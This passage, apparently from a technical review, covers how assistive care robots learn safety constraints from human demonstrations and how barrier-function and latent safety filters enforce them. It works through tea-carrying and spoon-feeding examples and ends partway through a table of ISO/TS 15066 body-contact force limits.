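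Here $r(\xi)$ is the trajectory's reward, $\mathbb{1}_c(\xi)$ is 1 if the trajectory obeys $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $Z_c$ is the sum of $e^{r}$ over all trajectories that obey $c$. The learner looks for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable.

Suppose a carer can carry the tea 60 centimetres over the lap, 80 around the knees or 100 behind the chair, and the reward is minus one for every 10 centimetres. With no constraint, the carer should choose the route around the knees about 12% of the time. If the route over the lap is forbidden, the figure rises to 88%. Ten demonstrations that all go around the knees are therefore about 570 million times more probable if the lap is forbidden than if there is no constraint.

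Forbidding the route behind the chair too would raise the probability again, to 100%. Forbidding anything that nobody demonstrated makes the demonstrations more likely, so maximum likelihood alone would ban all of it. But banning the route behind the chair makes the ten demonstrations together only 3.6 times as likely. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add constraints one at a time, starting with the one that raises the likelihood most, and stop when the gain gets small. With a suitable threshold, the robot would ban the lap and leave the route behind the chair open.

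Their method works with a finite list of situations and actions. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to continuous movements with a neural network that estimates how likely each action is to be allowed in each situation. Training alternates between two steps, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a small grid world. First, a policy finds the best route under the current constraint. Then, if that route goes somewhere the expert did not, the learner marks that region as forbidden. The two steps repeat until the policy reproduces the expert's behaviour.

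The network scores a whole trajectory by multiplying the scores of its steps, which can make it very strict. If each of the spoon's 200 steps scores 0.99, the whole trajectory scores only 0.13. Many methods in this family limit only the average total cost. If a scald has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that scalds someone on one trip in a hundred is within the limit. Setting the limit to the lowest possible cost, usually zero, makes it a hard constraint.

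### Human demonstrations in simulation

Most of this work uses computer-generated demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, instead recorded a person steering simulated robots with a keyboard, 40 times for each of four tasks. Their method, SafeQIL, learns how much future reward to expect from each action. A second network predicts whether a situation resembles the demonstrated ones. When a situation does not, the robot receives a penalty, and training lowers the value of its actions there below that of the most similar demonstrated situation.

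The table gives the average safety cost per run, with the task reward after the slash. The unconstrained learner maximizes reward. VICRL is a later method related to Malik and colleagues' method.

| Task | Unconstrained learner | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 49 / 27.5 | 63 / 21.9 | 34 / 5.3 | 0 / 11.4 |
| Circle within a boundary | 392 / 58.8 | 5 / 26.3 | 29 / 27.1 | 0 / 24.3 |
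| Press buttons | 299 / 19.5 | 35 / −14.1 | 70 / −3.8 | 0 / 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245 / 1.5 | 56 / −9.1 | 57 / −0.6 | 0 / 7.5 |

The human never violated a constraint, while every learned policy did. In the goal task, VICRL did worse than the learner that ignored safety. In the last two tasks, both constrained methods had negative reward, so they avoided violations partly by not completing the tasks. The results also varied widely between training runs, with SafeQIL's cost of 70 in the button task having a standard deviation of 73.

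SafeQIL doesn't produce an explicit constraint, which is a drawback for assistive robots. An occupational therapist could look at an explicit constraint, such as a forbidden region around the person's lap, and see that it is too small. The therapist would find it much harder to check a network's estimate of how familiar a situation looks, or to revise that estimate when the person's needs change.

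### Learning without unsafe data

Trial and error is dangerous near a person, and recordings of violations are hard to collect ethically. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, try to manage without either. Their method, counterfactual KKT, has the following steps:

1. Fit a model of the robot's motion to the safe demonstrations.
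2. Start from a demonstrated situation, slightly change the demonstrator's commands, and use the model to predict what would have happened.
3. Keep the predictions that earn more reward than the demonstrator did, counting an estimate of the reward still to come.
4. Train a neural network to treat these predictions as violations, while a simplified form of the KKT conditions fits it to the demonstrations.

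They prove that a prediction with more reward must break the constraint somewhere, if the demonstrator was globally optimal and both the motion model and the estimate of later reward are exact. The proof doesn't locate the violation. In training, they raise the network's average constraint value over the whole prediction, which in the tea example would make the side table look a little more forbidden along with the lap. They justify this with their finding that a large share of the points on these predicted paths were violations.

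They tested the method only in simulation. In four two-dimensional mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 0.71, where 1 is perfect. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also used data from possibly unsafe behaviour, averaged 0.43. Robots that planned with the new constraints spent 4% to 9% of their time in forbidden space, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Even robots that planned with the true map spent up to 6% of their time there, because the controller cut across corners. On five simulated walking and running robots, the new method led to 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE.

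The direction of an error matters as well as its size. In one test, a single unknown number limited how far a four-legged robot could move backwards. Its true value was −3. A simpler version of the method, which was given the form of the constraint, estimated −2.05, which would keep the robot out of some safe space. ICSDICE estimated −3.99, which would let the robot go almost one unit past the limit.

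Some researchers use the inferred constraint to train a control barrier function, which is meant to keep the robot inside the safe set. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) assume they have the equations of motion and a controller that does the task but ignores safety. They compare where that controller takes the robot with where the expert takes it, infer a constraint from the difference, and use it to label simulated runs as safe or unsafe. They then train the barrier function on the labeled runs.

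With this filter, a simulated point robot never collided, a pendulum left its safe region in 0.2% of runs, and a car collided in 1.8%. A quadrotor hit the ground in 17.1% of runs, or 9.3% with a slower training procedure. When the researchers trained the filter on the true labels instead, the quadrotor crashed in 1.5% of runs, so most of its crashes came from errors in the inferred constraint. A neural barrier function also lacks the proof of correctness that some older construction methods provide.

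Yang and Sibai build on a theorem by Qadri and colleagues that, under ideal conditions, such methods recover the set of all situations from which failure is unavoidable. This set can be larger than the set of failures. For example, it includes a mug moving too fast to stop before it reaches a person's lap, even while the mug is still over the table. The boundary of the set therefore depends on how quickly the arm carrying the mug can stop, so a limit inferred from a carer's arm may be too loose for a heavier robot arm that brakes more slowly.

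### What every demonstration has in common

Another approach needs no assumption about cost. If a carer's path varies from day to day but the mug is always upright, being upright probably matters. Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *Shades of Success*, make this measurable. They line up 30 successful demonstrations by stage of the task and compute the position and orientation of one object relative to another at each stage. A direction of movement or rotation counts as constrained if the demonstrations vary little along it:

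$$\sigma_i < \sigma_{\text{pin}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation along direction $i$ and $\sigma_{\text{pin}}$ is a fixed threshold. The allowed deviation then scales with $\sigma_i$. Across seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg, the method recovered the expected constraints with 94% accuracy. It grades a movement after the fact and does not limit the robot while it moves.

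The demonstrations came from scripts that randomized where the objects started and how the robot carried them. Without that variation, every feature of the motion would have looked like a constraint. A carer's demonstrations vary much less when they all take place in one bedroom where the bed and table never move. From thirty mornings of these recordings, a robot could wrongly infer that the mug must pass exactly 12 centimetres from the lamp.

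### Habits and joysticks

In demonstrations, a habit can look like a rule. If the carer goes around the knees because the kettle used to be on that side, ten repetitions still make it look 570 million times more probable that the lap is forbidden. The calculation treats each trip as an independent decision, so repeating the habit strengthens the false conclusion.

The assumed goal may also be wrong. The carer may dislike reaching across people enough to walk an extra 30 centimetres to avoid it. The 60-centimetre path is then equivalent to a 90-centimetre one, so the carer would choose the 80-centimetre detour even if no point were forbidden. The detour alone therefore doesn't show whether the robot should treat avoiding such reaches as a hard constraint or a soft one. As Liu and colleagues note, different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Most of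 these methods avoid the problem by assuming that the reward is known.

The equipment can also lead a learner to infer false rules. Suppose someone uses a joystick that moves the robot arm along one axis at a time, and needs to bring a mug 40 centimetres to the right and 30 centimetres forward. They have to move it 70 centimetres, although the diagonal is only 50. A learner that assumes free movement will infer that something on the diagonal is forbidden. Chou and colleagues' first method can avoid this mistake if the engineers include the joystick's restriction among the known limits on commands, because the method is limited to paths that respect those limits.

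Tremor, fatigue and poor depth perception are harder to write down as limits on commands. One could treat them as general inefficiency and raise $\delta$, but the number of alternatives that can be identified as unsafe then falls quickly. In Vanc and colleagues' experiment, wrapping a cable took more than 2.5 times as long by joystick as by hand guiding. If time is the cost, $\delta$ would have to be at least 1.5 for the joystick recordings, and an alternative would count as unsafe only if it took less than 40% of the demonstrated time. The keyboard in Papadopoulos and Vouros's study may have had a similar effect. In the goal task, their human scored 11.4 and the unconstrained learner scored 27.5, but these totals don't show whether the human scored lower because of caution or clumsy steering.

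A false constraint can be dangerous. In Yang and Sibai's point-robot test, the expert's paths stayed fairly close to the obstacle, and the learned constraint wrongly forbade the open space further out. A feeding robot with this error might have nowhere to withdraw the spoon when the person coughs.

### Rules that no demonstration touched

Demonstrations can also fail to reveal a constraint. Suppose the person has a feeding tube on the side away from the table. If no path shorter than the demonstrated ones goes near the tube, the tea demonstrations contain no information about it, however many there are. Chou and colleagues' parametric method can at least label that area "unsure" if the assumed shape allows a second forbidden region. The robot may then be unable to do much if it treats unsure areas as forbidden, or may catch the tube if it treats them as allowed.

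Nearly all of these methods also assume that every demonstration is safe. If a hurried carer takes tea straight across someone's lap and happens not to spill it, the integer program records every cell on that path as allowed. Chou and colleagues relax their program to cope with conflicting data, but the relaxed version can ignore only some of the inferred unsafe paths and none of the demonstrated safe ones. A single risky shortcut would therefore keep its cells marked as allowed, however many other demonstrations avoid them. Someone would have to review the recordings before training, and might not notice the risk in a video where nothing spills.

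Prabhakar and Billard (2021), in *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, address several of these problems by learning from failures. Their motivating example is the assistive wheelchair, whose users are often novices and cannot be expected to drive optimally. Their algorithm takes imperfect and failed demonstrations and works out which situations led to the failures, without asking the user to mark them. It uses these to learn a safety function, which a filter uses to correct commands as the wheelchair moves. Users can also rank demonstrations by how safe they felt, so the limits can differ between people.

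As with the 60-centimetre path, the learner has to work out which part of a failed run was bad, because the label only marks the run as a failure. But the failure actually happened, so the learner doesn't have to infer it by assuming that the driver wanted the shortest route. Learning from failures suits wheelchairs better than hot drinks, because researchers can accept a slow bump against a door frame to get a data point, but not a scald. For tea, they could record spills with cold water and a manikin, which would show where the liquid lands but not how a person would flinch.

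## Proofs that a safety filter keeps a learned robot within limits

A policy trained by imitation may occasionally move the robot into the region around someone's lap, even if an occupational therapist has marked that region as forbidden. A safety filter is a separate controller between the policy and the motors. It checks every command and changes those that would take the robot out of the safe set. This makes safety easier to prove, because the proof has to cover only the filter and the robot's motion. The proof holds even if the policy has millions of adjustable numbers that nobody understands.

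### How a barrier function limits speed

Suppose a spoon must stay at least 10 centimetres from a person's face. If $d$ is the distance in metres, the constraint is $h = d - 0.10 \ge 0$. A filter could let the spoon approach at full speed and stop it when $h$ reaches zero, but a real arm would overshoot. A control barrier function slows the approach in advance by requiring

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

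where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and the gain $\alpha$ is a positive number that engineers choose. Far from the face, $h$ is large and the spoon may approach quickly. At the limit, $h$ is zero and the spoon may not approach at all. If the robot always uses its full allowance, $h$ decays as $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which gets closer and closer to zero but never reaches it. A slower approach keeps $h$ above that curve, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

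If the gain is 2 per second and the spoon is 0.15 metres from the face, $h$ is 0.05 metres and the spoon may approach at no more than $2 \times 0.05 = 0.10$ metres per second. If the policy commands 0.25 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 0.10. At 0.12 metres from the face, the limit falls to 0.04 metres per second.

The filter should otherwise leave the policy alone. At each step it solves

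$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^{2} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

Here $f$ describes how the situation changes without any command and $g$ how the command changes it, so the left side of the constraint is $\dot h$. A problem with a squared objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program, and this one is small enough to solve many times a second. If the arm accepts velocity commands and the face is still, the answer is simply

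$$u^{*} = u_{\text{policy}} + \max\{0,\ -\alpha h - n^{\top}u_{\text{policy}}\}\,n,$$

where $n$ is a vector of length one pointing from the face to the spoon. The filter changes only the part of the motion that heads for the face. If the policy also wants to move the spoon sideways at 0.12 metres per second, it still can.

The face usually moves. If the person leans in at 0.15 metres per second, the spoon has to back away at 0.05 to keep the gap from closing faster than 0.10. The filter therefore needs either a measurement of the person's motion or a worst-case assumption about it.

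Real filters also act in steps. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, use a version that compares $h$ before and after each action:

$$\frac{h(x_{t+1}) - h(x_t)}{\Delta t} \ge -\alpha h(x_t), \qquad\text{or}\qquad h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \alpha\,\Delta t)\,h(x_t).$$

With ten actions a second and a gain of 2, each action may use up at most a fifth of the remaining distance to the limit. With a gain of 20, the right side becomes $-h(x_t)$, so a spoon 5 centimetres inside the limit could end the next step 5 centimetres beyond it without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the gain multiplied by the time step must not exceed 1.

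### Three centimetres of error

The proof applies to the distance that the filter uses, which comes from a camera. Suppose the camera overestimates this distance by 3 centimetres. When the spoon is 15 centimetres away, the filter uses 18 and allows an approach at 0.16 metres per second instead of 0.10. The spoon then slows as it should and settles at a measured distance of 10 centimetres. The true distance is then 7 centimetres, but the filter logs no violation.

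Engineers can add the error to the limit, so that the spoon stops at a measured 13 centimetres. The proof then holds again if the error never exceeds 3 centimetres, though the spoon will sometimes stop 16 centimetres away because the camera errs in the other direction. A maximum error is hard to establish around hair, blankets and a hand that comes up to wipe the mouth.

Delay has a similar effect. If the filter uses images that are 0.2 seconds old and a cough throws the person's head forward at half a metre per second, the head travels 10 centimetres, which is the whole margin, before the filter can detect the movement.

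### Braking distance and reachability

So far we have assumed that the arm can change speed instantly. Suppose it can instead brake at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared. From 0.25 metres per second it then needs $0.25^2/(2\times 0.5) = 0.0625$ metres to stop. A spoon moving towards the face at that speed from 15 centimetres away still satisfies the 10-centimetre limit, but even with the hardest braking it will stop 8.75 centimetres from the face. A barrier function for this arm therefore has to depend on speed as well as distance.

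Reachability analysis finds such situations systematically. It computes a value $V(x)$, the smallest margin that the robot will ever have if it does its best from now on:

$$V(x) = \min\big\{h(x),\ \max_{u} V(x'_u)\big\},$$

where $x'_u$ is the situation one step after command $u$. For the spoon above, $h$ is 0.05 but $V$ is −0.0125. The situations with negative $V$ form the "backward reachable set", the term that *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) uses for everything that leads inevitably to failure. The calculation also yields a recovery policy, which always picks the command with the best $V$. The simplest filter lets the task policy run while $V$ is positive and switches to the recovery policy when $V$ is about to reach zero.

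The exact method requires equations of motion and a grid over every combination of positions and speeds, which is practical only for systems with a few variables. Someone must also write $h$ as a formula, and there is no convenient formula for whether a bowl of soup is about to spill.

### Filters that work on camera images

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) replaced the equations with a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the "latent") and predicts how that list will change after an action. They trained a classifier to distinguish latents of spills from the rest, and used its output in place of $h$. Reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions then produced an approximate $V$ and a recovery policy, without any further real spills. They call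 the result a latent safety filter.

They tested it on a real robot arm picking up an open bag of Skittles. The training data were 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. To get a reliably bad policy, they trained one on 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed so that nothing fell out. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single sweet. A second policy, trained on careful demonstrations, dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

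The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a table covered in black cloth. It did not prevent spills from bags of classic or peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer and have different contents. It began to intervene with the classic ones, but too late. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the vision network recognised the bags as similar, but the world model could not predict how differently they would move. A dressing robot could have the same problem with two sleeves that look alike but stretch differently.

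Nakamura and colleagues say that their filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the approximate $V$ can all contain errors. They switch to the recovery policy while the estimated $V$ is still somewhat above zero, and note that others do so to allow for numerical error or delay. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) likewise treats such filters as empirical safeguards. The method starts from a theorem, but the evidence for it is experimental. In simulation, the filter steered a car clear of an obstacle from 240 of 250 starting situations in which that was possible. In another simulated task, it cut the share of runs in which an arm knocked over a neighbouring block from 36% to 20%, with 50 runs per condition. The hardware comparison of learned policies used a bag of sweets and had 15 runs per condition. The filter can protect only against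 outcomes that the world model can predict. Predicting them requires recordings of some failures, and researchers cannot ethically record injuries as they did spilled sweets.

Later work addresses some of these weaknesses. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user choose what to forbid while the robot is in use by supplying an image of the unwanted outcome. The original filter needs retraining for each new constraint. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses feedback about the world model's errors to adjust the safety analysis, and tests this on a simulated car and arm. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) allows for disturbances in the world model's predictions, and its tests include simulated pouring by an imitation-learned policy.

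### What the encoder drops

A latent filter cannot react to something that the latent leaves out. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball rolling through a maze with one extra block in a random place. The block was plainly visible in the camera images, but the world model's encoder, trained only to predict motion, discarded almost all information about it. The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair.

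This filter nevertheless had a statistical guarantee. Using a method called conformal calibration, Mootz and colleagues took one hazard from each of 598 recorded runs, scored them all, and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score, so that the filter would accept a new hazard of the same kind at most 2% of the time. The guarantee held in the test, where the filter accepted 1.8% of all hazards, but it accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. Most hazards evidently involved the fixed walls, which the filter could avoid from the ball's position alone. A feeding robot's filter could similarly meet a 2% target across all hazards and do much worse on the rare ones near the eyes.

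The guarantee also assumes that hazards during deployment resemble those in calibration. Here the calibration hazards came from random pushes, and extending the bound to pushes a planner would choose is future work.

The filter was also far too cautious. When the goal was reachable, the ball stalled in 61% of runs and reached the goal in 39%, whereas it reached the goal in 72% without a filter. A filter using a separate encoder trained only to recognise hazards did much better. It missed 2.9% of the block's hazards, and the ball stalled in 22% of runs and reached the goal as often as it did without a filter. However, the ball touched the walls in 6% of runs, compared with 1% for the first filter.

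Braking always keeps a ball in a maze safe, so stopping only delays it. The proof requires a fallback action like this, one that keeps the robot safe starting from any situation where recovery is still possible. Physical care often has no such action. A robot that stops with a spoon between someone's teeth may hurt them when they cough, and a robot that stops halfway through lifting someone leaves them suspended.

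### Policies that always converge

Instead of correcting a policy from outside, designers can restrict training to policies with a useful property. The classic example is SEDS ("stable estimator of dynamical systems"), which Khansari-Zadeh and Billard published in 2011. It learns from demonstrations a velocity for every position of the robot's hand:

$$\dot x = \sum_k w_k(x)\,A_k\,(x - x^{*}).$$

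Here $x^{*}$ is the target, the weights $w_k(x)$ are never negative and add up to 1, and the matrices $A_k$ give the direction and speed of movement in different regions. Training fits the weights and matrices to the demonstrations under the condition that $v^{\top}A_k v < 0$ for every nonzero vector $v$. The squared distance to the target then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\lVert x - x^{*}\rVert^{2} = \sum_k w_k(x)\,(x-x^{*})^{\top}A_k\,(x-x^{*}) < 0$$

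everywhere except at the target itself. Wherever the hand starts, and wherever a bump sends it, it keeps getting closer until it arrives. Copying errors can bend the path but cannot make it run away, which is the danger that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for ordinary behaviour cloning.

The condition also rules out some useful movements. Because the hand can never move away from the target, it cannot back out from under a table before reaching up. Later methods allow such paths by using the demonstrations to learn either a different measure of progress or a smooth distortion of space in which the demonstrated paths get steadily closer to the target.

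However, a proof that a robot will reach its target does not always show that it will avoid harm. Zhang and colleagues note that a proof of convergence can imply safety when the measure of progress also defines a safe set. With SEDS, the proof shows that the robot's hand stays inside a sphere around the target, with a radius equal to the hand's starting distance. That sphere may contain nothing fragile when the robot is putting a cup on an empty shelf, but it contains most of a person's face when the target is their mouth and the robot's hand starts 30 centimetres away. The policy also keeps commanding movement toward the target when a person's hand is in the way, and how hard the robot then pushes depends on its low-level controller.

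### Guarantees inside the learned policy

Researchers have also built safety conditions into imitation learning itself. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, describe two early examples. In one, Yin and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to imitate an expert under conditions that guarantee stability and safety, for systems whose equations of motion are linear and do not change over time. A robot arm near a person fits that description only approximately, and only over small movements.

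Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022) used control barrier functions to extend a safe expert controller's guarantee to a policy that imitates it. The extended guarantee, called "input-to-state safety", allows the robot to leave the safe set by an amount that depends on the size of a disturbance, which can be the copying error. Suppose the learned policy's speed toward the face is always within 0.02 metres per second of a command that satisfies the barrier condition. Then $\dot h \ge -2h - 0.02$, so $h$ cannot fall below −0.01 and the spoon stays at least 9 centimetres away. This works only if the copying error is small at every step, which ordinary behaviour cloning does not ensure.

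### Letting users set the boundary

Yang and colleagues designed SECURE to let people without robotics training define the safe set by demonstration. Demonstrating a collision would be dangerous, so people instead demonstrate "near-dangerous" situations, which the robot would have to pass through before a collision. The person holds an arm as close to the stationary robot as feels acceptable, then closer than that. A neural network learns a function $h$ that is positive for the first kind of situation and negative for the second. While the robot works, the filter draws a batch of possible actions from the policy, keeps those that satisfy the barrier condition, and averages them. If the average fails the condition, the filter uses the kept action closest to the average.

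On a simple simulated problem with a known answer, the learned function classified 4.1% of unsafe situations as safe. In a food-cutting task on a real robot arm, policies without the filter touched a person's arm with the knife in all 10 runs. With the filter, the knife touched the person's arm in none of 10 runs, and the robot finished cutting in nine. With so few runs, the true contact rate with the filter could still be about one in four.

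Twelve people then took part in a user study. In the first session, each guided the arm by hand through placing a cup of coffee, five times. The researchers replayed the movement and paused it at four points, where the participant showed safe and unsafe arm positions and cup angles. In the second session, participants reached for a book and looked up pages while the robot served the coffee beside them. Each did 12 trials, three in each of four conditions. The conditions covered every combination of a policy from the participant's own demonstrations or everyone's and a barrier function from the participant's own demonstrations or everyone's. The table gives the average ratings.

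| Data for the policy | Data for the barrier function | Task (max. 105) | Safety (max. 42) | Perceived safety (max. 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 73.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| Own | Everyone's | 77.1 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Everyone's | Own | 81.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Everyone's | Everyone's | 73.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

Participants gave the highest ratings to a shared policy with a personal barrier function, which makes sense if people agree on how to put down a cup but not on how close it should come to them. With a shared barrier function, one participant said the robot seemed to aim the cup at their face, while another found it overcautious. But none of the differences was statistically significant, and every condition used a filter, so the study cannot show whether the filter made people safer or feel safer.

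The method of marking the boundary also assumes that users can move their arms around the robot. Someone with a high spinal cord injury would need a carer to do it, and the boundary would then reflect what the carer thinks is comfortable. Yang and colleagues say SECURE offers empirical assurance rather than a guarantee, partly because it relies on users to supply good examples. SECURE also needs a model of how the robot moves.

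### Making the demonstrations safer

A filter can help during demonstrations, before the robot has learned a policy. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) asked 20 people to fly a simulated lunar lander with two joysticks. In each of three environments, each person gave 10 demonstrations with the filter and 10 without it. The filter had no information about where the person wanted to go. Away from obstacles, it compared the person's command with that of a controller designed only to keep the lander upright and clear of obstacles, and blocked the person's command if the two disagreed. Close to an obstacle, that controller took over.

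Participants completed 96.0% of their flights safely with the filter and 38.5% without it. In the hardest environment, a narrow passage, people who started without the filter never succeeded unaided, while those who had first practised with it succeeded unaided 18% of the time. Without the filter, training data for that environment would have been scarce or missing.

The filter also made people fly more slowly. In the easiest environment, successful flights took an average of 27.0 seconds with the filter and 15.5 without it, and the filtered flights ended at about a third of the speed. A policy trained on such data will tend to copy the slowness, which might suit a task like feeding someone.

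Broad and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train a policy on the filtered demonstrations. In the narrow passage, the policy avoided the obstacles only with the filter running. This fits the account of compounding error, because the filtered demonstrations show little of how to recover from dangerous positions. The paper supports this result with plotted flights but gives no success rates. The filter also has no safety proof, because it relies on penalties and a distance chosen by experiment.

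### When the constraints conflict

All the proofs about barrier functions assume that some command satisfies the condition. Suppose the spoon has to stay 10 centimetres from both the face and the person's hands, and the person raises a hand to wipe their mouth, so that the spoon is midway between a hand and face 18 centimetres apart. The spoon is 9 centimetres from each, so both values of $h$ are −0.01 and the filter requires the spoon to move away from both at 0.02 metres per second. No command can do that, so the quadratic program has no solution, and the robot does whatever its programmers chose for that case.

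The usual remedy is to let one constraint give way at a price:

$$\min_{u,\,\delta \ge 0}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^{2} + p\,\delta^{2} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h_{\text{face}} \ge -\alpha h_{\text{face}}, \quad \dot h_{\text{hand}} \ge -\alpha h_{\text{hand}} - \delta.$$

The larger $p$ is, the less the filter uses $\delta$. The guarantee covers only the face constraint, so someone has to decide in advance which constraint matters more. Even the face constraint can fail if the person leans in faster than the motors can withdraw the spoon.

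Andrews and colleagues studied the same conflict during training. In their simulation, a car must limit its total acceleration and also brake for a pedestrian who appears suddenly. To stop within a distance $d$ from speed $v$, it has to decelerate at $v^2/(2d)$ or more, which can exceed the acceleration limit. The demonstrations came from a noisy automatic driver that hit the pedestrian in 18% of cases. A policy trained to imitate this driver under the acceleration limit alone hit the pedestrian in 31% of cases, so adding that limit made the policy more dangerous than its demonstrator. The rate was 14% when both constraints had equal weight and 0% when the pedestrian constraint ranked first.

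They proved that when the constraints are ranked, their training method satisfies the more important one and violates the other as little as possible. The proof requires a convex problem, but training a neural network is not convex, and the experiment uses a toy problem. Still, the result suggests that giving every desirable rule for a care robot equal weight could be worse than ranking the rules.

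### Why the proofs break at contact

Zhang and colleagues explain that contact makes a robot's equations of motion switch abruptly, as when a sponge touches skin or goes from sticking to sliding. A single smooth barrier function often stops being valid at the switch.

With a force limit of 5 newtons, for example, $h = 5 - F$. In free air the force is zero and movement does not change it, so the barrier condition allows any speed. When the spoon touches something with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, each further millimetre of movement adds a newton. With a gain of 2, the permitted speed instantly drops from unlimited to $2 \times 5 / 1000 = 0.01$ metres per second. If the spoon arrives at 0.10 metres per second and the robot needs a tenth of a second to react, the spoon travels another centimetre and the force reaches 10 newtons, twice the limit.

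A filter that keeps working during contact has to slow the robot before it touches anything, which requires a rough estimate of the surface's position and stiffness. Zhang and colleagues suggest separate certificates for the different kinds of contact, but the filter must then detect which kind is occurring, and a wet cloth can switch between sticking to skin and sliding over it several times in one stroke. Force limits are also harder to build into a filter because they can depend on acceleration and other higher-order changes in the motion, just as the limit in the braking example depended on speed.

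Another approach uses an "energy tank", which tracks how much energy the controller may still put into the robot's movement. When none is left, the controller can no longer push harder. This needs no model of the surface, and Zhang and colleagues report that it helps to prevent runaway forces even with delays. However, it does not account for contact area. The tip of a fork can deliver the same energy as the back of a spoon to a much smaller area of skin.

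### Letting the spoon in

The robot has to suspend the 10-centimetre rule at every mouthful to deliver food. Engineers could keep the rule for the eyes and open a narrow corridor to the mouth when the person is facing the spoon with their mouth open. Distance no longer protects the mouth inside the corridor, so safety there depends first on whether the decision to open the corridor was right. That decision relies on perception, which a barrier function cannot prove correct.

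Once the robot touches the person, the force depends on its speed and on how easily the arm gives way. Suppose the robot misjudges the position of the mouth by the same 3 centimetres as before and presses against a lip or the palate. An arm that behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre will push with up to 30 newtons. To keep the force under 5 newtons, the stiffness must be below about 170 newtons per metre. A softer arm follows its path less accurately, so designers cannot reduce the stiffness indefinitely. But a stiffness limit still restricts the force when the camera's position estimate is wrong, as long as the error is no larger than assumed.

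The robot also has to restore the keep-away rule carefully. If the mouth detector briefly classifies the mouth as closed while the spoon is still inside, the original barrier function applies at a distance of zero. $h$ is then −0.10, and a gain of 2 requires the spoon to retreat across the person's teeth at 0.20 metres per second or faster. A feeding robot needs a separate rule for withdrawal, with its own limits on speed and force, and should restore the keep-away distance only after the spoon is out.

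## Measurements of harmful contact, and the standards and laws that use them

Before a safety filter can limit the force of a spoon, someone has to choose the limit. For factory robots that may touch people, the usual source is ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. Its table gives force and pressure limits for 29 points on the body, from the forehead to the calf. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, contains the same table and explains where the limits come from. The pressure limits are based on an experiment in which volunteers signalled when pressure became painful. The force limits are based on a review of 180 publications and should prevent even minor injuries.

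### Pressing until it starts to hurt

Researchers at the University of Mainz ran the experiment with 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66. According to DGUV, 57 were men and 40 were metal workers. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* says the researchers held each person still in a frame and pushed a plunger with a rounded square face, 14 millimetres across, against one body point at a time. They increased the force by 2 to 5 newtons a second until the person pressed a button when it first hurt. This produced about 9,000 usable measurements.

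Researchers measure pain partly because they cannot deliberately injure volunteers. Pain also begins at lower loads than injury does; *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens et al., 2022) cites early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the load at which pain begins.

However, most of the volunteers would already have felt slight pain at the pressure limits. The specification sets each limit at the third quartile of the measured thresholds, so three quarters of the thresholds were at or below it.

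Most of the other values in the specification were provisional, and the Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, ran new tests from 2015 to 2019 to replace them. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a hand-cranked version of the Mainz plunger, used for pressing, and a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kilograms, used for brief impacts. The operator released the pendulum from higher and higher positions until the volunteer said "stop". The threshold lay somewhere between the last two blows, so the researchers used the midpoint. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense up before a blow. The tests involved 112 people, and none was injured.

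In each cell of the table, the first number is the limit from ISO/TS 15066 and the second is the limit that Behrens and Pliske recommend.

| Body point | Pressing, force (N) | Pressing, pressure (N/cm²) | Impact, force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
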